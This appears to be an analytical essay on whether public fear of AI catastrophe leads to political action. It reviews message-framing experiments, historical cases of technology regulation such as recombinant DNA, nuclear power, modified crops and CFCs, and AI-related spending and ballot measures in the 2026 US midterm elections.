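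The four authors are campaigners as well as researchers. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which in March 2026 joined the Future of Life Institute and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. The authors think the risk of extinction is real, so they have no obvious motive to play it down. But they had a strategy to recommend and ran the test that supported it themselves.

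A British trial gives them some independent support. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Jobs came first in the American test but did only moderately well here, perhaps because the American test had no environmental messages. Extinction came last in both tests. Social Change Lab has its own background in climate activism. According to its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion.

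### Do people act, and do the effects last?

More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. That figure combines all the messages, so it doesn't show whether messages about extinction produced fewer signatures than messages about jobs.

Many people who say they would sign a petition about AI don't sign one when given the chance. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Almost 43% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample did. The link appeared on the survey's last screen, and some people were probably tired of the survey by then.

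The study also gives reason to doubt that messages about jobs will lead people to protest. Reading a fictional politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3 to 3.5 points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar problem in their focus groups. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

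More generally, a message's effect on people's opinions may not predict its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to change people's opinions and persuade them to sign real petitions or give money to charity. Across 14,779 people, the chatbots had sizable effects on behaviour, but these effects were not correlated with the chatbots' effects on attitudes. If the same holds for warnings about AI, campaigners can't tell which message will get the most signatures from how many minds each one changes.

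None of these experiments counted votes or calls to officials. Only Battiston and colleagues checked whether a message about AI still had an effect months later, and they did not test a message about extinction.

### Does September 2026 refute the case against extinction messages?

Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone spread across X and led the news. Its reach makes it hard to maintain the strong form of what Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested ten months earlier, that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the idea of extinction.

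Their main claim, though, was about sustained mobilization, and they had already accepted that extinction warnings can win short-term attention. Campaigners can also pay for that attention. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while a single paid collaboration with another YouTube creator received 1.6 million. Coxon also spoke after a summer of real incidents and amid anger over data centers, so his audience already had the concrete examples that Trippenbach and colleagues thought it needed.

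Protests are a rough measure of action. PauseAI's largest demonstration before September, in London in February 2026, attracted about 300 people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI on 21 November. Hundreds more marched through London on 5 December in a protest for AI regulation and against data centers. Attendance at PauseAI's events had more than tripled, but a petition against one proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town had collected over 1,800 signatures earlier in the year.

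Such local anger may not lead to limits on frontier systems. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab observed that resistance to AI remained scattered and addressed specific harms instead of the larger risks. But participants in the Engagious groups supported measures such as a compulsory "kill switch" and government testing whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which gives some reason to think that opposition to specific harms and opposition to the larger risks can be joined.

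Extinction warnings may work better on legislators than on the public. The Effective Altruism Forum post that recommends against leading with extinction in public also reports that ControlAI's three-person team used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

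## When has public fear of a technology led to controls on it before?

Public alarm about a danger usually fades before anyone has solved the problem. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in a 1972 essay about pollution, much of which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces. At first only experts and a few pressure groups worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure society can fix the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the cause of the problem, as drivers do from the cars that produce smog. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. A newer problem then draws the public's attention, and the old one returns to the news only now and then.

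Downs expected this of problems that hurt a minority, that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that no longer excite anyone. AI catastrophe fits the second condition well, because many people find AI useful and a few make fortunes from it. It doesn't literally fit the first, since extinction would hurt everybody. But the harm wouldn't be felt until it happened, so people have even fewer daily reminders of it than of other people's poverty.

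Downs noted that agencies and programmes founded at the peak of public attention almost always outlast that attention, citing the Office of Economic Opportunity, part of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. Congress replaced the office in 1975, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, outlived it. Hogwood (1985) found that successors typically replace new government bodies in this way, and that governments do most of their founding and reorganising while public concern is at its peak or just afterwards. If AI follows the same pattern, the months after September 2026 matter more than the years that follow.

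Attention alone is not enough to change policy, according to the political scientist John Kingdon. In a 1984 book, summarised in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), he described three "streams": the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections, lobbying and the public mood. The streams mostly move independently, and a major change becomes possible when they meet during a brief "policy window". Most windows close unused, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out, because attention moves on before officials can design a solution from scratch. Successful advocates therefore write their proposals first and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait" for a problem to attach them to (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

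Disasters often open these windows, but some do so better than others. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares several kinds of these "focusing events". The 1989 spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised. The effects of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face look more like those of Three Mile Island. The break-in frightened people who understood it, but there was no visible damage to show on television.

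### Do governments do what majorities want?

Even lasting public concern may not change policy. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and people cared about the issue. They concluded that opinion was often a direct cause of policy. Concern about extinction from AI only weakly meets these three conditions. YouGov's figure was lower in June 2025 than in April 2023, it had dropped and recovered in between, and few voters rank AI among their main issues.

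Thirty years later, Page and Martin Gilens published a much gloomier study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken a coincidence for influence. If rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, policy will match majority opinion even when officials listen only to the rich. So they used a single statistical model that included the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

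Taken alone, the views of average citizens predicted policy well, but that effect almost vanished once the model also included the views of the affluent and of interest groups. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens favoured it. The chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

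Critics have since found serious weaknesses in this result. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) used the same data and found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) questioned whether the method could identify anyone's independent influence. Gilens and Page replied to several critics that none of the objections undermined their central claims.

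In May 2026, Enns reopened the dispute in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. He pointed out that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might make between them. Before any correction for measurement error, the preferences of such families correlate at 0.94 with those of middle-income families (1 would be a perfect match). Because the two groups want nearly the same things, the model's results depend heavily on how the researcher corrects for errors in the polls. When Enns treated the public as one group, public opinion predicted policy about as strongly as the positions of interest groups did.

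Enns's objection seems right, which means the data can't show that ordinary Americans have no influence. The data also can't show that they have as much influence as billionaires, because the polls include too few billionaires to measure theirs. One of Gilens and Page's simpler findings holds either way, because it doesn't rely on a model. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time, compared with about 30% for narrow majorities. Opponents can block a bill at many points in American government, which gives an advantage to those who prefer the status quo. At the federal level, this favours companies that want no new law over the 86% of Americans who want independent safety standards for AI.

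### Cambridge pauses genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might create a dangerous microbe, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. The public became involved the following year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when a local weekly newspaper exposed Harvard's plans for a laboratory for this work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci and several Harvard scientists opposed the laboratory. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the City Council held two hearings before overflowing audiences and voted 5–4 on 7 July 1976 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments.

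The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the question. Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research, but the city manager rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose local residents instead, including a doctor and a public health nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal guidelines. In February the council voted down a complete ban proposed by Vellucci, then made almost all of the board's recommendations law, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

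The law required laboratories to write safety manuals, train all their staff and submit to a city biohazards committee. In 1981 the council voted 8–1, with Vellucci still opposed, to extend the rules to private companies and make them share the cost of an enforcement staff (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

Public fear stopped some experiments in one city, Cambridge, for about seven months, and it may even have helped the industry afterwards. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the most restrictive biosafety law in the United States unexpectedly made Cambridge a good place for biotechnology companies. The historian Robin Scheffler agrees. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports his view that settled rules gave lenders and property developers the assurance they needed that laboratories would be a safe long-term investment. This is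 plausible, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies to Cambridge anyway.

The public's part in making the law is easier to establish. Scientists raised the alarm and federal officials wrote most of the precautions, but the federal guidelines gave the city no power over laboratories, and residents and councillors had to get that power themselves.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

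On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but for several days nobody knew whether the accident would get worse, and about 140,000 people left the area. An anti-nuclear movement already existed, and two years earlier police had arrested more than 1,400 protesters who occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. In May 1979 tens of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in Washington.

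Many of the marchers wanted no more reactors. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the federal government instead toughened inspections, improved operator training and overhauled licensing. Yet American utilities stopped ordering reactors, and for decades people on both sides of the nuclear debate credited or blamed the accident for this.

The US nuclear industry was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities had ordered dozens of reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand had grown more slowly than utilities expected, while reactors became more expensive to build. Koomey's short answer in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear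 power's decline?* (2013) was "no". The other 60% of cancellations came later, and new safety requirements made half-built plants slower and more expensive to finish, so fear probably ended some projects. But the industry was already in financial trouble, whereas frontier AI companies find investors easily.

### The freeze movement and the 1987 missile treaty

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple, and it gained a mass following after Ronald Reagan became president and expanded the American arsenal. Up to a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution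 in 1983, but the Senate didn't, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against a candidate who had endorsed the freeze.

Neither country froze its weapons. But in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's compliance. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

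Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives them a great deal of credit. In November 1981, amid huge demonstrations in Western Europe against new American missiles, Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. This "zero option" became the basis of the treaty. Others credit the missiles, which NATO deployed from 1983 despite the protests, with giving the Soviets a reason to bargain. A third group emphasises Gorbachev's wish to spend less on weapons.

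These accounts explain different things, so all of them may be partly right. Protest helps explain why an American president made such an offer, but not why the Soviets refused it for years and then agreed. If Gorbachev had not come to power in 1985, the freeze movement might now look like a mass protest that achieved very little.

### Modified crops in Europe

Ships carrying genetically modified American soybeans reached Europe at a bad time, in the autumn of 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, after officials had insisted for years that beef was safe. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which already had members and offices across the continent, campaigned against the soybeans, and supermarkets began to remove modified ingredients from their own products.

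From late 1998 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for more than five years. It then introduced strict rules for labelling and tracing them, and since 2015 it has let each member country ban their cultivation, which more than half have done. The only modified crop European farmers have grown in any quantity is an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But the EU has kept importing millions of tonnes of modified soybeans for animal feed, and shops don't have to label meat from animals that ate them.

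Public opinion clearly mattered here, though not only through governments. Supermarkets acted faster than legislators because they could lose customers within a week. Some scholars also stress commercial interests, because European farmers and chemical companies had little to gain from American seeds and may have been glad of the protection. Timing also helped, because Europeans in 1996 only had to refuse a technology they didn't yet depend on. In the United States, farmers had planted modified soybeans on about half their soybean land by 1999, before most shoppers had thought much about them. Banning a technology that is already in wide use means taking something away from people who depend on it. AI in 2026 is much closer to the American case because it is already widely used.

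### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, environmental groups pressed for a ban, and the United States prohibited CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Then the public lost interest, much as Downs would have predicted, and manufacturers found other uses for the gases. But environmental lawyers remained interested, and in 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the American government for failing to do more.

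British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they decided to eliminate them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these controls, but the public's role in it was indirect. The public was much more alarmed about spray cans in the 1970s than about ozone during the negotiations, which were mostly conducted by scientists, diplomats and companies. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, with about a quarter of world production, had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. It had already lost its American aerosol business, it feared more national rules that would not apply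 to its foreign rivals, and it could hope to sell the substitutes. The fear of the 1970s had therefore changed what DuPont wanted, years after most people had stopped worrying.

### Can frightened people make bad rules?

Public fear is a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is. People overestimate vivid dangers, and the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described can make a small danger seem enormous. Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power. Coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so stopping a reactor and burning coal instead probably caused more deaths.

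The American evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because if money was the main reason utilities stopped building reactors, public fear wasn't responsible for most of the coal. Germany is a clearer example. Within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors to close temporarily, and they never reopened. Economists later estimated that the fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power killed hundreds of people a year.

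Genetically modified crops are harder to judge. A European Commission review in 2010 covered 130 research projects and concluded that the technology was no riskier in itself than ordinary plant breeding. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared for people's health and partly to avoid losing European customers. Opponents of the crops say they also objected to patents on seeds and to heavier use of weedkillers, and that people are entitled to know what they eat. That is a good argument for labels, but it does little to justify keeping out a crop that regulators have found safe.

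In other cases, the public's fear was justified, or at least did little harm. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had agreed on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and waiting would have made the damage worse. In Cambridge, the debate over recombinant DNA research led to a modest safety law despite early, lurid talk of monsters, because the city council paused only the riskier experiments and gave a group of residents time to examine the evidence. Careful study doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. German Chancellor Angela Merkel also appointed a commission, which endorsed giving up nuclear power after about two months.

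A better safeguard is to ask what people will do instead. Germany burned more coal after closing nuclear plants, whereas refrigerator makers replaced CFCs with less harmful gases. A badly designed limit on AI could also lead to a worse alternative, for example if it slowed the most careful company and left the most reckless one in front. It could also delay medicines that AI might help to discover. These possible harms are a reason to design controls well, but they would justify having no controls only if the chance of catastrophe were tiny, and many of the people building AI don't think it is.

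### What the successful campaigns had in common

Five famous cases can't prove a general rule, particularly as people tend to remember campaigns that ended in a treaty and forget the ones that petered out. But certain advantages recur:

| Technology | Demand | Available substitute | Who had to comply | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A ban or strict rules in one city | The same research in safer laboratories | Two universities, later some companies | City biohazards committee |
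| Nuclear power | Anything from safer reactors to none | Coal and gas | Dozens of utilities | Federal inspectors |
| Nuclear missiles | A mutual freeze | Thousands of other nuclear weapons | Two governments | Inspections on site |
| Modified crops | Keep them out, or label them | Ordinary crops | A few seed companies, many food sellers | Genetic tests on food |
| CFCs | Stop making them | Other gases | A few dozen manufacturers | Trade records and air samples |

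In every case, some organisation also kept working after press coverage faded, whether it was a city committee, Greenpeace or a group of environmental lawyers. Nuclear power shows that the advantages in the table don't guarantee the outcome campaigners want. Its opponents had most of them but had different goals, and the rules that followed made reactors safer without imposing the ban many had asked for.

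Frontier AI clearly has one of the advantages, a small number of producers. Only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, can build the most capable systems, and they depend on advanced chips from even fewer manufacturers. That would make a limit on frontier AI easier to enforce than one on ordinary software. This advantage may not last, because methods spread and computing gets cheaper.

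The demand is less clear because campaigners variously ask for a pause, a ban on superintelligence, a kill switch, independent testing or fewer data centers. Testing has broad public support, but a halt has much less. Some of these demands are also hard to write into law. There is no agreed test for when an AI system becomes a superintelligence, whereas inspectors can measure a missile's range.

AI campaigners have lasting organisations, some more than a decade old, but few people turn out for them. About 1,000 people came to PauseAI's rally in London, while the freeze movement filled Central Park. In Cambridge, a small group won with only five votes on the city council, but a national limit on frontier systems would need many more.

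A safe substitute exists for some uses of AI but not for all. A hospital can read scans with a specialised program that could never take over anything. But companies are racing towards superintelligence because they expect it to do what lesser systems can't, so nobody can offer them a harmless alternative with the same rewards, the way chemists did for refrigerator makers.

Inspectors can only partly check compliance with AI controls. Large data centers are easy to find because they use so much power, but an inspector outside the building can't tell whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. CFCs were much harder to hide. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they traced much of it to eastern China. AI requires closer inspection, and rival governments would have to negotiate whether to accept it.

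The companies' own interests may matter more than any of this. DuPont came to support controls when it faced rules at home that its foreign competitors did not, and had something else to sell. Some senior people in AI, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, already say they want binding limits that apply to everyone. But no American law has yet cost their companies what the aerosol ban cost DuPont, and the companies have no safer product that would earn as much as the one they are racing to build.

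## Did American voters act on their concern in 2026?

Democrats won the US midterm elections in a landslide on 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They gained seven seats and control of the Senate, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), and flipped more than 40 House seats. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

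Public First, a network that campaigns for AI safety rules, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they were asked about them, but there is much less evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe decided any race.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single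 set of national rules that would override state AI laws. It has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

Public First, which launched a few months later to oppose it, also has an arm for each party. It wants binding rules for the companies that build frontier systems, and much of its money comes from one of them, Anthropic. The company gave $40 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's donations on elections, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. But the non-profit passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Other donors may have supplied that money, but a large gift for other purposes still makes it easier for a group to spend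 its other donations on elections.

Two smaller groups attacked the industry as a whole. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with backing from union members and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of that month. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead the other group, Tomorrow Together. Gage calls both groups populist because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology. They want candidates to fear taking the industry's money.

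Published totals for AI spending on the elections range from $43 million to $250 million, mostly because people counted different things. WYSU (2026) reported that OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, had counted $43.3 million by mid-July, well before the general election campaign. The $250 million total in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. For AI groups alone, Gage gives $72.3 million and Stan gives $79 million, from two different trackers. Totals can differ even for a single race. Gage found $3.2 million in official records and $4.8 million in press reports for Leading the Future's spending on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina.

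Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pro-industry super PACs reported only $27.9 million in independent expenditures (payments for things like advertisements for or against a candidate), including just over $20 million from Leading the Future. Some of the $140 million may have been promises, and some probably paid for staff and for campaigning that doesn't count as an independent expenditure. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

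The safety and populist groups reported $44.4 million in independent expenditures, well above the industry side's total, although Axios had described safety groups in July as far behind in fundraising. This comparison covers only spending that the public can see.

### The Manhattan primary

Almost a third of that money went to a single contest in June, the primary to choose the Democratic candidate for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, and Rogelberg (2026) at $27 million.

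Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. This appeared to be a victory for Leading the Future, which aimed to make an example of a politician who had regulated AI. Cryptocurrency companies had used the same approach in 2024, when they spent heavily to defeat critics and reward supporters.

But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Unlike Bores, he supported a moratorium on data centers, according to an article on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group. In his victory speech he mocked "the two big AI companies" for taking an unusual interest in the seat. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Lasher might be worse for the industry and that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores. The network released a statement that praised "strong and smart guardrails" and did not name Bores.

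Voters in the 12th district therefore had no straightforward way to vote against AI safety, so the result can't show whether they cared about it. The safety side's $15 million was not enough to elect its best-known candidate. Bores told Sledge that the spending had at least drawn attention to AI.

A race in Utah the same week is slightly better evidence that a politician can oppose the AI industry and still win an election. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won, Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

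### The November results

After June the super PACs became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where one party's candidate is almost certain to win.

A super PAC that backs a certain winner can advertise a high win rate, and the new member of Congress may feel grateful. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how little such numbers mean. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

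Gage's results for the AI groups are as follows:

| Group | What it wants | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won in safe seats and one Florida House race |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | To make AI money a liability | All six of its targets lost |
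| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI money a liability | All five of its targets lost |

Leading the Future suffered its worst defeat in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First's results are the most informative, because the network backed candidates in both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, both of whom won. It also announced $15 million to help a dozen Republicans in Congress whom it considered supportive of AI security. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed a Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz,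 the Democrat backed by Leading the Future. If voters had chosen mainly on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done better and Moskowitz worse.

The populists' perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their eleven victories were over ten people. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the swing against Republicans can't easily explain his defeat, but incumbents lose for many reasons. Before the election, industry groups complained that their opponents would take credit for victories they hadn't caused (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*), and although the complaint was self-serving, it was largely right.

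Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) made a similar case with a scorecard of politicians' records on AI. Of the 15 House Republicans known by the next day to have lost, 13 counted as AI "boosters". This would be good evidence if boosters were much less common among the Republicans who kept their seats, but Newsweek did not make that comparison. A better test would compare how boosters and non-boosters did in pairs of districts with similar voters and similar presidential results.

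### How can 56% and 1% both be right?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (De Pinto, 2026) also found that over half considered data centers a major factor, though not the most important one. Other polls from around the election seem to contradict this: a New York Times/Siena poll that let people answer in their own words (cited by Hashim and colleagues), an October NBC poll (cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all*, 2026), and polling by the Republican firm Cygnal (cited in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

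| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centers were the most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

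The first three polls made people choose one issue. The exit poll let them call any number of things a major factor, and it explicitly mentioned data centers. A voter who was angry about grocery prices and also disliked a nearby data center could belong to both the 56% and the 99%. Polls about extinction show the same pattern, in which many people agree that a danger is serious but few put it first.

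Economic issues came well ahead of AI among voters' concerns. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's respondents were most concerned about economic issues. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters for the five issues that most affected their vote. Inflation and the cost of living were included by 60%, jobs and the economy by 39%, and healthcare by 34%. About a quarter said they had meant their vote as a message against Trump.

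Reason argues that this understates the importance of data centers, because people blame them for expensive electricity. That's a fair point, since a vote about the cost of living may partly be a vote about data centers. But if voters opposed data centers because of electricity prices, the election had less to do with fear of losing control of AI.

Voters can also have an opinion on data centers without switching parties because of it. De Pinto found that most people who opposed having a data center in their community voted Democratic, but that most Republicans opposed it too and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. This casts some doubt on the exit poll by the advocacy group Climate Power, reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. That advantage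 would have won Democrats few votes if the people who agreed with them on data centers were going to vote for them anyway.

Candidates behaved as if the issue mattered. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on advertisements that mentioned data centers, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Both parties ran such ads. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats attacked technology companies or data centers on air.

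These advertisements may not have worked. Reason reports that Democrats who emphasised data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, so that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. The pattern may instead arise because campaigns advertise most in close races, where the winner's margin is small whatever the advertisements are about. Neither explanation suggests that the issue moved many votes between the parties.

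### Forty votes out of forty-one

On 3 November, local voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centers and some other developments.

Not all of these votes stopped construction. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or criticised data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Nine of the 40 were advisory. Only five imposed a complete ban, while twelve imposed partial bans, some only on large facilities. Three towns in Maine chose six-month moratoriums.

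Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Conneaut and Defiance, for example, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned all data centers (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Towns usually hold such votes because a developer wants to build there or because opponents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates the average American's opposition. Still, in a May 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, which Lichtenberg notes is more than opposed a nuclear plant. In October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. A year earlier, 44% of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but support has almost certainly fallen.

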